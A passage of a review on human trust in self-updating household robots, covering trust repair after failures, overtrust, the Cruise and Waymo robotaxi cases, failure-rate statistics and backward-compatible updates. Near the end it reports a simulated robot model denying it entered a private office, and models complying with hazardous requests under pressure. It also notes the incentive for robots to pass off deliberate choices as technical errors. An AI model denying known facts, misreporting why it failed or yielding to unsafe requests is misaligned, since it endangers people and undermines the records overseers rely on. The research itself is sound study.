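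Familiarity may not have helped the Fetch robot because its errors were hard to predict. A person can plan around a robot that always confuses the same two mugs, but not around one that misses a different object each day. An experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues supports this idea. They had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a robot arm, which failed on the second, fourth and sixth. For some people it failed the same way each time, either freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Others saw each of these failures once. Trust fell less when the failure was always the same.

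When a robot changes itself, an update may remove a mistake its owner has learned to live with and introduce one she has never seen. Even if the robot makes fewer mistakes overall, she may trust it less for a while, with good reason, because she can no longer tell when to step in.

### How a robot can show what it has learned

A person who teaches a robot usually has to guess what it has learned. Dallas and colleagues describe studies where the robot learned only after the lesson ended. People could not see which demonstrations were useful, so they tended to repeat themselves and stick to safe demonstrations, which gave the robot less varied examples to learn from.

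*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) distinguishes implicit from explicit ways of closing this gap. A robot communicates implicitly when its behavior during the lesson reveals what it has learned. For instance, it may try the task and stop when unsure, or show two ways of doing it and ask which is better.

A well-chosen question can make this more informative. Suppose the care robot has learned which cup to fetch but not where to put it. It could show the woman two movements that both reach for the blue cup, one ending at her left and the other at her right. Because the movements differ only in where they end, she can see that the robot knows which cup to fetch and is unsure where to put it. Two movements chosen at random might also differ in speed, height and grip, and she would have trouble working out what the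 robot was asking.

Explicit communication adds a signal made to inform people. The robot's software extracts something a person can understand from the network, such as the places the robot has learned to reach, and highlights it on a screen. Signals can also use sound or touch. A network's knowledge doesn't divide neatly into parts, so any simple display leaves much of it out. Ayub and colleagues suggest the more modest step of telling people how often they have taught an object and how many pictures the robot needs to perform acceptably. This would have helped students who saved four or five pictures and wondered why the robot kept getting the object wrong.

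There is fairly good evidence that feedback from a robot improves people's teaching. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) used a driving simulator in which people demonstrated how to drive and the robotic learner gave them feedback. Two kinds of flaw in the demonstrations became smaller. The learner then did better on new tasks, though this improvement was only just statistically significant (p = .045).

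The evidence on trust is weaker. Habibian and colleagues conclude from their review that communicating a robot's learning can increase trust, but a more recent experiment shows how much depends on the details. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people steer a robot arm with joysticks while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them to reach it. The software combined the two commands:

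movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The value of α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the robot's confidence in its guess. A confident wrong guess therefore pulls the arm away from where the person wants it to go. Without feedback, the person has to infer the robot's goal from the pull.

Belsare and colleagues tested four kinds of feedback. The robot either drew a box around its best guess or said it aloud, and in two of the four versions it also displayed or spoke its confidence in the other candidates. The guessing and steering software stayed the same. Feedback brought the robot's guesses closer to what people wanted, and people had to correct the robot less. But trust rose in only one case, when the robot showed just its best guess during the harder of two tasks, sorting recycling from a cluttered table. Trust averaged 5.52 out of 7 in that case, compared with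 4.56 without feedback.

People's preferences also changed with the task. When shelving groceries, 52% liked the full visual display best and 24% preferred the single box. For the recycling task, 16% chose the full display and 48% the single box. People apparently like seeing more detail when they have little else to look at. The robot in this experiment was showing a momentary guess rather than a lasting skill, and a display of everything a robot has learned in a month would be much more crowded.

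In the tangram experiment, people rated the robot higher if it acknowledged its failures, even when it said only that something might have gone wrong and asked them to fix it if necessary. The difference was clearest when the robot had missed its grip or misplaced a piece. Since every acknowledgment came with an apology, the experiment cannot show whether people valued the courtesy or the information, which is what would help the woman decide whether to move her hand.

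People's trust is calibrated only if they know where the robot's abilities end, so a higher trust rating is not enough. A series of successful demonstrations does not show them those limits. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a user study that combined examples containing errors with self-explanation, in which learners put the reasoning into their own words. The study found only a trend toward better memory of the robot's policy with this help. After an update, the care robot might show the woman one way of carrying the kettle that works and one that would spill the water, and ask her which is which before it pours her tea.

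## How is trust lost, and can it be regained?

Suppose the robot spills the kettle. How much trust it loses depends partly on why the woman thinks it happened. She may think a worn motor let the handle slip, which shows her a limit of the robot's ability. Or she may think the robot has learned that carrying the kettle fast leaves time for one more chore before noon, which suggests that it puts chores ahead of her safety.

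### Errors and choices

Esterwood and Robert's *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022) sorts such failures by the three qualities Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named. A robot violates trust in its ability when it makes an unintended mistake, in its integrity when it is dishonest or breaks its word, and in its benevolence when it works against the person it is supposed to serve. Nearly all experiments up to then had dealt with mistakes, and none had explicitly tested a violation of benevolence.

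In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared a mistake with a deliberate choice that had the same result. In a video-game setting, 44 students each played two military missions, following a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half, though an experimenter in the next room controlled it in both cases. Early in each mission, the partner steered the student safely around an explosive. Later, it led the student toward an explosion that went off a few meters ahead but did no harm.

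The partner then explained itself. In one mission it blamed a sensor that was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other it said it had picked the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. The table shows the students' average ratings, from 1 to 5, for human and robot partners combined.

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
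|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner admitted an error, its ratings for benevolence and integrity returned almost to their initial levels, and its rating for ability partly recovered. After it admitted a deliberate choice, its ability rating recovered slightly, its integrity rating stayed low, and its benevolence rating fell below its level just after the explosion.

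Robot and human partners fared alike, with benevolence ratings ending at 2.7 for both after a choice and 3.8 after an error. Kox and colleagues had expected students to judge errors more harshly when the partner was a robot, and choices more harshly when it was a human. With 22 students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Both partners were also game characters, and the students could not reply to them.

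Every student received an explanation, so part of the recovery in trust after an error may reflect a few minutes without another explosion. That doubt does not affect the comparison between the two explanations. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than their partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The woman might likewise forgive the robot for a bad motor, but if the cause was something the robot taught itself overnight, there is no separate part to blame.

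These results give manufacturers an incentive to have robots describe every mishap as a technical error, because a robot that does so will get better ratings than one that admits to a choice. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, where explanations that blamed outside factors repaired trust best and those that admitted a failure of integrity did worst. The paper itself tests explanations given during the violation. But if the robot did choose speed over the woman's safety, her trust ought to fall. She also needs to know whether the cause was a technical error or a choice, because a new motor will not change the robot's priorities.

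### Apology, explanation, denial and promise

Researchers mostly study four things a robot can say after a failure. The kitchen examples below are illustrations.

| Repair | What it does | After a spilled kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Expresses regret and admits fault | "I'm sorry I spilled the water." |
| Explanation | Gives the reason | "The handle was wet and my grip slipped." |
| Denial | Rejects the blame and points elsewhere | "I held it properly. Something else went wrong." |
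| Promise | Commits the robot to doing better | "I'll carry it more carefully tomorrow." |

Strategies for repairing trust overlap in practice. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology, including an explanation, a promise and an offer to put things right, so two experiments on "apologies" may have tested quite different statements.

That may be one reason why results vary so much. In the studies that Esterwood and Robert reviewed in 2022, apologies repaired trust in three cases, failed in two and damaged it in one. Explanations worked once and failed five times. Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts at repair with saying nothing. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that repairs helped, especially apologies and explanations, but that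 Esterwood considers the effect too small to be useful in practice.

Denial looks like a poor choice when people can see what happened. In *I don't believe you* (2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them, and they were more likely to retaliate if it denied this than if it apologized. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that denial also made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation.

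Actions may repair trust better than any of these verbal responses. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment with a robot that repeatedly let people down, found that compensation was the most effective repair. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. That is surely right for a misplaced cup, but if there is boiling water on the floor, the woman might prefer the robot to ask before it moves.

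### Repeated failures

Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes than after one. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports an experiment in which people worked with a robot that made a mistake, offered one of the four repairs, and then made further mistakes. The experiment involved 240 participants and three mistakes, according to *Robot* (2023), a news item from the University of Michigan School of Information. By the end, no repair had fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness, perceived ability or perceived integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore its perceived benevolence. Denials were the least effective repair throughout.

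A larger online experiment suggests that the effect of a robot's apology also depends on how people see the robot. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had people inspect boxes that a virtual warehouse robot picked for them. In most groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten turns, and then apologized, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. Each group had 80 people. Before the task, participants rated how capable of feelings the robot seemed. For each extra point on that rating, the change in trust after an apology was 0.44 points more favorable, but the rating made no difference after a promise.

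A company could exploit this by making its robots seem more sentient than they are. Esterwood and Robert point out that many scholars would call that deception. They also point out that successfully repairing trust in a robot that can't do the job leads people to trust it when they shouldn't.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest picture of how trust changes within a single session. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a speaker and a small screen for a face. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task it succeeded once and looked glad. Then it failed, showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100.

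| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |
| Share of the loss recovered by the apology | 44% | 38% |

The students' trust had averaged 65.3 before they worked with the robot, so a success, a failure and an apology left it about where it began. The apology mostly restored the sense that the robot was friendly and communicated well, and did less for its perceived competence. The share of students who would have given the robot another similar task fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

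The robot apologized after every failure in this experiment, so the results don't show how far trust would have recovered without an apology. It also showed a glad face with every success, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the face from the effect of the robot's work. Still, the pattern matches what Esterwood and Robert found after three mistakes, when apologies restored the impression of goodwill but not the impression of ability, which is reasonable because an apology gives no evidence that the robot can do the task.

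"Three strikes" also overstates the case against recovery. The robots in these experiments apologized and then failed again within minutes, on a schedule the researchers had set, so the experiments could not show whether a month of correct performance would restore trust. In Guo and Yang's model, trust recovers after a failure through a run of successes.

### What a promise to improve is worth

A robot's promise to do better is nearly meaningless if the robot cannot change, because the same software in the same situation will tend to make the same mistake. A robot that learns could keep that promise, so people have more reason to believe it, provided that the next update addresses the cause of the failure without creating new problems.

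Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. But *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) found that people trusted a robot less after it made and broke a promise than after it gave a general apology. The study was online, and the robot's fault was that its words did not match its behavior, which is milder than causing a physical injury such as a scald.

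Nesset and colleagues found that a broken promise left people less trusting than no promise, which disappointed hopes alone would not explain. In the earlier example of Chen and colleagues' model, a failure halves trust and then adds 0.5. If a promise first raises the woman's trust from 4 to 5 out of 7, the next failure lowers it to 3. Without the promise, her trust would fall from 4 to 2.5, so the broken promise should still leave her slightly more trusting. A plausible reason for the difference is that people treat the second failure as a breach of integrity as well as a lack of ability, while the model has only one kind of failure.

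This makes a general promise risky for a robot that updates itself often. The robot usually can't know in advance whether an update will improve it, and the woman can't easily tell afterwards. If it used to spill the kettle on one morning in twenty and the update changed nothing, there would still be a 36% chance of her seeing twenty mornings in a row without a spill. In the University of Michigan School of Information news item, Esterwood advises that a robot should be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to win back trust.

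A narrower promise is safer. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a delivery robot blames a smudged camera and adds, "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again." Someone can check that the lens is clean. The care robot could offer to go back to its old way of carrying the kettle until the woman agrees to the new one. It can keep that promise the same morning, and she has already seen the old way work.

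### People who follow a robot they have seen fail

Trust can also survive when it shouldn't. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor, a fire alarm went off, and the robot directed each person toward an exit. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the door they had entered.

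The result surprised Robinette and colleagues, because in their own earlier simulations one mistake had badly damaged people's trust in the robot. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) ran a virtual evacuation with 319 people. An apology or a promise persuaded people to follow the robot again if it came when the robot next asked for their trust, but not if it came straight after the mistake. Nayyar and Wagner (2018) also found late repairs more effective, in *When Should a Robot Apologize?* Esterwood and Robert's review, however, describes the evacuation experiments as evidence for prompt apologies. Waiting to apologize makes practical sense for a home robot too, because the woman most needs to hear about last night's spill when the robot next reaches for the kettle.

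People may have followed the real robot so readily because smoke and an alarm left them little time to weigh its record, and because it seemed to have been put there to guide them, which gave it some authority. They may also have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger. Some may have followed for reasons other than trust, but they would have been in just as much danger if the robot had led them into a dead end.

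Later work found similar deference without smoke. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) stationed a robot outside a locked student dormitory, where it asked passersby to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, but 16 of 21 did when it posed as a food delivery robot. *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) asked people to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images. A robot then disagreed with them at random, and people reversed their decision in most of those cases, which made their performance much worse.

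These situations are different, and none reproduces the fire alarm test at scale, but they suggest that seeing a robot fail does little to stop people from overtrusting it. The woman might rate her robot 3 out of 7 after a spill and still follow its instructions when the kitchen fills with smoke.

### Cruise

Two well-documented robotaxi cases show what happens to trust outside the laboratory when a machine fails and its maker has to account for it. The robotaxis were not self-evolving agents, since company engineers wrote their updates.

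On the night of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, judging the cars unsafe for public operation and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. The department said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video but that a poor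 internet connection had probably prevented this. Staff had decided to rely on the video to show what happened and did not mention the dragging. The firm criticized poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but it did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

In the terms of Kox and colleagues' experiment, the crash was an error, while Cruise's silence looked like a choice. Cruise dealt with the software fault relatively quickly, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision, but the recall did not resolve its failure to report the crash fully. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a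 false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine as part of a deferred prosecution agreement.

Cruise never regained its place in the robotaxi business, though the crash and its handling were not the only reasons. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed, and moved the technical work into driver assistance for its own cars.

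### Waymo and the school buses

With Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the problem is instead whether its fix worked. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta recorded six.

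Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars on November 17, 2025, and it filed a formal recall on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. The fault could cause a car to pass a bus after first slowing down or stopping for it, as Coglianese (2026) describes in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...*

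The violations continued. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The total number of incidents is hidden from the public.

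The update may still have made a difference, because far more time passed after it than between the start of the investigation and the update. If, hypothetically, the cars committed 12 violations in the three months before an update and 20 in the year after it, most of the violations would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell by more than half. A fair comparison would also need the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period.

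Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a car can illegally pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. As of early December 2026, the query is open, and NHTSA has not decided whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later violations.

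## How much does a good record say about a robot that has changed?

Regulators are still asking whether one software update fixed Waymo's cars. A household whose robot updates itself faces a similar question after every update, usually with far less data. Suppose the care robot carries the kettle once each morning and has made 300 trips without a spill. How far the household can rely on that record depends on how many of those trips the current version made.

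### Counting clean mornings

A run of 300 successes doesn't show that the robot never fails. If it spilled the water on 1% of mornings, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make such a run less likely still. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three:

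upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tasks without a failure

The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule applies only to a record with no failures, and a single spill in the 300 mornings would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule also assumes that the failure rate stayed the same. If the robot revises its way of carrying the kettle every 50 mornings, only the last 50 belong to the current version, and the limit rises to 3/50, or 6%. After ten months without a spill, the family could rule out only a spill rate above about one morning in 17. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the robot replaces each version after 50 mornings.

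The 6% is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the current version may well be much safer than that, but the family can't show it from those 50 mornings.

### Giving old evidence part of its weight

Ignoring the other 250 mornings seems wasteful if the new version closely resembles the old ones. A compromise is to count each old task as a fraction of a new one. At half weight, the robot has 50 + 250/2 = 175 effective tasks, and the limit falls to 3/175, or about 1.7%.

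Statisticians call this method a power prior. For any failure rate *p*, the probability of 250 clean tasks is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The method raises that expression to a power *a* between 0 and 1. With *a* = ½, the result is (1 − *p*)¹²⁵, the same as for 125 clean tasks. Multiplying by (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ for the current version's 50 clean tasks gives (1 − *p*)¹⁷⁵. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the first morning, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1.7%. The method would discount old failures in the same proportion as old successes.

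The result depends heavily on the chosen weight:

| Weight of each old task | Effective tasks | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6.0% |
| ¼ | 112.5 | 2.7% |
| ½ | 175 | 1.7% |
| ¾ | 237.5 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

A flat discount also treats last month's version and last year's alike. If a batch's weight instead halves with every later update, the six batches count as only about 98 tasks, which gives a limit of 3%. The sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on never reaches 100, so under this discount a robot that keeps changing every 50 tasks can never show a failure rate below 3%, even after years without a spill.

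The limit is therefore reliable only if the weight is justified, and the clean record itself can't justify it. Suppose the latest update made the robot worse, so that it now spills on 4% of mornings. It would still have a 13% chance of getting through its first 50 mornings after the update without a spill, and a family that used half weights would then put the limit at 1.7%, less than half the true rate.

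We can better judge how much the record still counts by looking at what changed. If the update only added a note about where the family keeps the cups, the kettle record should count almost in full. It gives much less reason for confidence after a round of retraining that altered the whole network. The robot's history also helps if it records more than spills. For example, measurements of how far the kettle tilts on 50 mornings can reveal a change in handling long before the robot spills any water. The most direct evidence comes from giving the old and new versions the same tasks and counting how often they behave differently.

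### Improvements that bring new errors

The family also has expectations about where the robot fails, and a change in the robot can make them wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that it can be trusted on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions by continuing to trust the software on those patients.

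Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it adds no errors where the earlier version was right. A globally compatible update meets this standard in every case, while a locally compatible one has to meet it only in cases where a particular user trusted the earlier version. If the woman never lets the robot near the stove, new errors there won't affect her.

Few updates meet the global standard, so they also define a compatibility score:

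*C* = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version succeeds at 80 of 100 test tasks and the new one at 85. If the new version still succeeds at all of the original 80, the score is 1. If it instead succeeds at all 20 tasks the old version failed but fails 15 that the old version completed, the score is 65/80, or 0.81. The success rate is 85% in both cases.

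The score, *C*, also makes the old record useful for judging the new version. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the update introduced an error, so its failure rate can't exceed the old rate plus (1 − *C*). If the old version failed at 1% of tasks and the score is 0.98, the new version fails at no more than about 3%. By the rule of three, showing that *C* is above 0.99 takes about 300 repeated tasks without a new error. This saves time when the repeats can run overnight in a simulator instead of over ten months in a kitchen.

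Ordinary training takes no account of compatibility. It minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For a yes-or-no question the usual choice is

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *p* is the probability that the network gives to yes. Nothing in the formula refers to the previous version, so a new error costs exactly as much as an old one. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

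*L*c = *L* + λ × *D*

*D* equals *L* on examples that the old version got right and zero on all others. With λ set to 2, an error on an example the old version got right is penalized three times as heavily as an equally confident error on one it got wrong. They also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but that pushes it to copy the old mistakes too. In their tests on three real datasets, developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little performance, but pushing for very high compatibility could make the new version noticeably worse.

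Using this on a robot would take extra work because the formulas require one right or wrong answer per case, but a robot makes hundreds of small movements before anyone can tell whether it has delivered the tea.

### A better assistant and a worse team

Bansal and colleagues built an online game to test whether incompatible updates hurt people. Paid players sorted boxes into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice would have earned zero on average, so players could make money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue square ones.

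After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, meaning that it introduced no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on blue square boxes that were also small. For other players the update did introduce new errors. Players did better with the compatible update than with no update, but worse with the incompatible one, because they had to learn again which boxes Marvin got wrong.

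The payoffs show why five extra points of accuracy were worth so little. A player who knew the old Marvin's errors exactly would accept its advice on 80 of every 100 boxes and earn $3.20 per 100. A compatible update would raise that to $3.40 once the player had learned the new pattern. In the worst case, an incompatible update would put all 15 of Marvin's remaining errors among the 80 boxes on which the player trusted it, and earnings would drop to 20 cents until the player noticed.

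Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty for errors to imitate work where mistakes are serious. If accepting wrong advice had cost only a cent or two, the extra accuracy would have mattered more. Working with boiling water is closer to the high-penalty game. The players saw a result after every box, so they could relearn Marvin's errors within minutes. The woman in the kitchen might wait weeks for the first sign that the robot now fails somewhere new, and she might be scalded when it does.

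Ordinary retraining produced many new errors in the three sets of real data, which covered repeat offending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second was always better at ranking cases by risk, on a standard measure, yet compatibility scores ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. Two classifiers that are both right on more than about 63% of cases cannot score as low as 0.40, so at least one of the pair with that score was a poor judge of individual patients.

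### Skills tested on an earlier model

Later researchers have measured such new errors, now often called negative flips, in updated language models. A self-evolving robot raises a related problem because it may keep its stored skills while the network that runs them changes. The skills then have a good record only with the earlier version of the network.

In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on computer desktops. The skills were small programs that tell a model where to zoom in on a screenshot before it clicks. They tested five skills with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude models and checked which skills were still worth using after each of the two moves to a larger model.

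No skill detectably switched from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, after a change of model. That is mildly reassuring, but it also means that the experiment had no example of the change for which people would want recertification. The experiment also did not show that the skills' effects stayed the same. Some shifted by several percentage points, and the tests were too small to rule out a shift of five points or more for any skill.

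The kind of software mattered much more than the model. On one collection of professional programs, the skills improved accuracy by 10 to 18 points. On another, the same skills made no difference or lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. So even a complete retest could be misleading. In one case, the researchers retested every skill on 12 applications and kept those that seemed to help or do no harm. On 24 other applications, the results were four points worse with those skills than with none.

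Their results also show that some apparent new errors are just luck. When the largest model replaced the middle-sized one, the outcome changed on up to 17% of tasks, but repeated runs of a single model, clicking without the skills, differed on up to 10%. A robot that succeeds at random 90% of the time would get a compatibility score of only 0.9 when compared with itself, so the old version needs a second run too, as a baseline.

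### From text to a robot arm

If the same skill can help in one program and hurt in another, evidence may not carry over even when the agent has not changed. Recent tests of general-purpose vision-language models as robot controllers show how large the difference can be. These models take in text and images and were not built specifically for robots.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but in the simulator they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

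These failures call for different responses. A robot that brings a knife because it misread the room lacks ability, and better vision might fix that. If the robot denies something it knows or suspects to be true, the failure is one of integrity. Such a denial would also make the record a family relies on less trustworthy, if that record includes the robot's own account of its day.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they caution that the figures don't reflect real-world rates. The figures therefore don't show that a household robot running Haiku 5.5 would hand over a knife three times in ten. The comparison with text is more informative, because both tests used the same models. Someone who had read only the written answers would have had little reason to expect either result.

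*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gives a more mixed picture. The benchmark has 11 tasks, each of which pairs a harmless request with a hidden hazard. In one, someone asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Each task comes in six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. If the model declines, the operator urges it to comply up to three times. Across six models, unsafe actions occurred in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of simulator episodes.

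Three open-weight models accounted for the increase. The rate for one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. Three closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable rise. Anthropic's results seem to conflict with this, but the studies tested different versions of Claude on different scenarios. Alt also always included the information revealing the hazard in the model's input, while the Claude models in Anthropic's simulator often failed to make sense of their environment. A model may be as careful with a robot arm as in chat when it has the relevant facts, but still be dangerous when it lacks them.

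In 73% of the unsafe episodes in Alt's benchmark, though, the model had pointed out the hazard before it went ahead, so missing facts do not explain most of the failures. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) likewise reports that refusals learned in text don't always carry over to robot control, but it used small samples and only one wording per task.

An old record should get partial weight only when there is some reason to think that the old and new situations are alike. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 98 safe answers in 100 in chat, but acted unsafely four times in five when it had an arm. Even at a tenth of its normal weight, the chat record would count as almost ten safe episodes, so a discount doesn't fix evidence this poor.

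### Do people carry their trust over?

Experiments by Soh and colleagues found that people are fairly selective about assuming that a robot that is good at one job will be good at another. People who had watched a robot do one task trusted it about as much on tasks they considered similar, and if it had succeeded, they also trusted it with easier ones.

People's trust in a robot seems to depend much less on its record once its surroundings change. In *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024), 26 people worked with a robot in a virtual spaceship, where it repaired damaged tubes. They then moved to a virtual warehouse and rated how far they trusted the robot with ten new jobs. Another 25 people rated it in the warehouse without ever having seen it work. The typical trust rating was 3.4 out of 5 in the first group and 3.3 in the second. The groups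 differed clearly on only one job, fixing broken equipment. The first group trusted the robot more with this, perhaps because they had seen that it had a welder.

The researchers then tried a faulty robot with 29 new people. During the training session it misheard an instruction, failed to recognize a damaged tube, got its welder stuck and announced a repair it had already finished. Trust in the warehouse was 3.35, almost the same as before. These people even trusted the robot to fix equipment more than people who had never seen it work did (3 compared with 2). But the robot recovered from each error within moments and worked properly for the rest of the mission, so they may reasonably have decided that it was good enough.

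In a third study, 52 people watched videos of the robot at work and rated their trust in it for other warehouse jobs. Overall, trust did not depend on how similar the jobs seemed. It rose with similarity for 12 people, fell for 23, and showed no pattern for 17. Law and colleagues conclude that how trust transfers between jobs depends on the individual. That may be so, but each person rated only four pairs of jobs, so a trend could easily appear by chance.

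Starting a robot's record afresh in a new place makes sense for some skills, since being good at repairing tubes is little evidence of being good at stacking boxes. It makes less sense for faults the robot would have anywhere. A robot that mishears "Gamma" as "Beta" on a spaceship will probably mishear instructions in a warehouse too.

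## Does learning new tasks make a robot forget old ones?

Training a robot on a new task can make it lose old skills, even unrelated ones. The students who taught a forgetful Fetch robot trusted it less after they saw it fail, but a lost skill isn't always so easy to notice. Several research groups studied forgetting in large robot models in 2026 and found that training can prevent nearly all of it in the scenes where the robot learned its tasks, but much less of it elsewhere.

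### How new training overwrites an old skill

Each round of training changes a network's weights slightly to reduce its error on the current examples. If every example shows a towel, the training program changes weights that the network also uses for cups, without checking whether errors on cups increase.

A made-up network with two weights is enough to show the problem:

grip force = *w*₁ + *w*₂ × hardness

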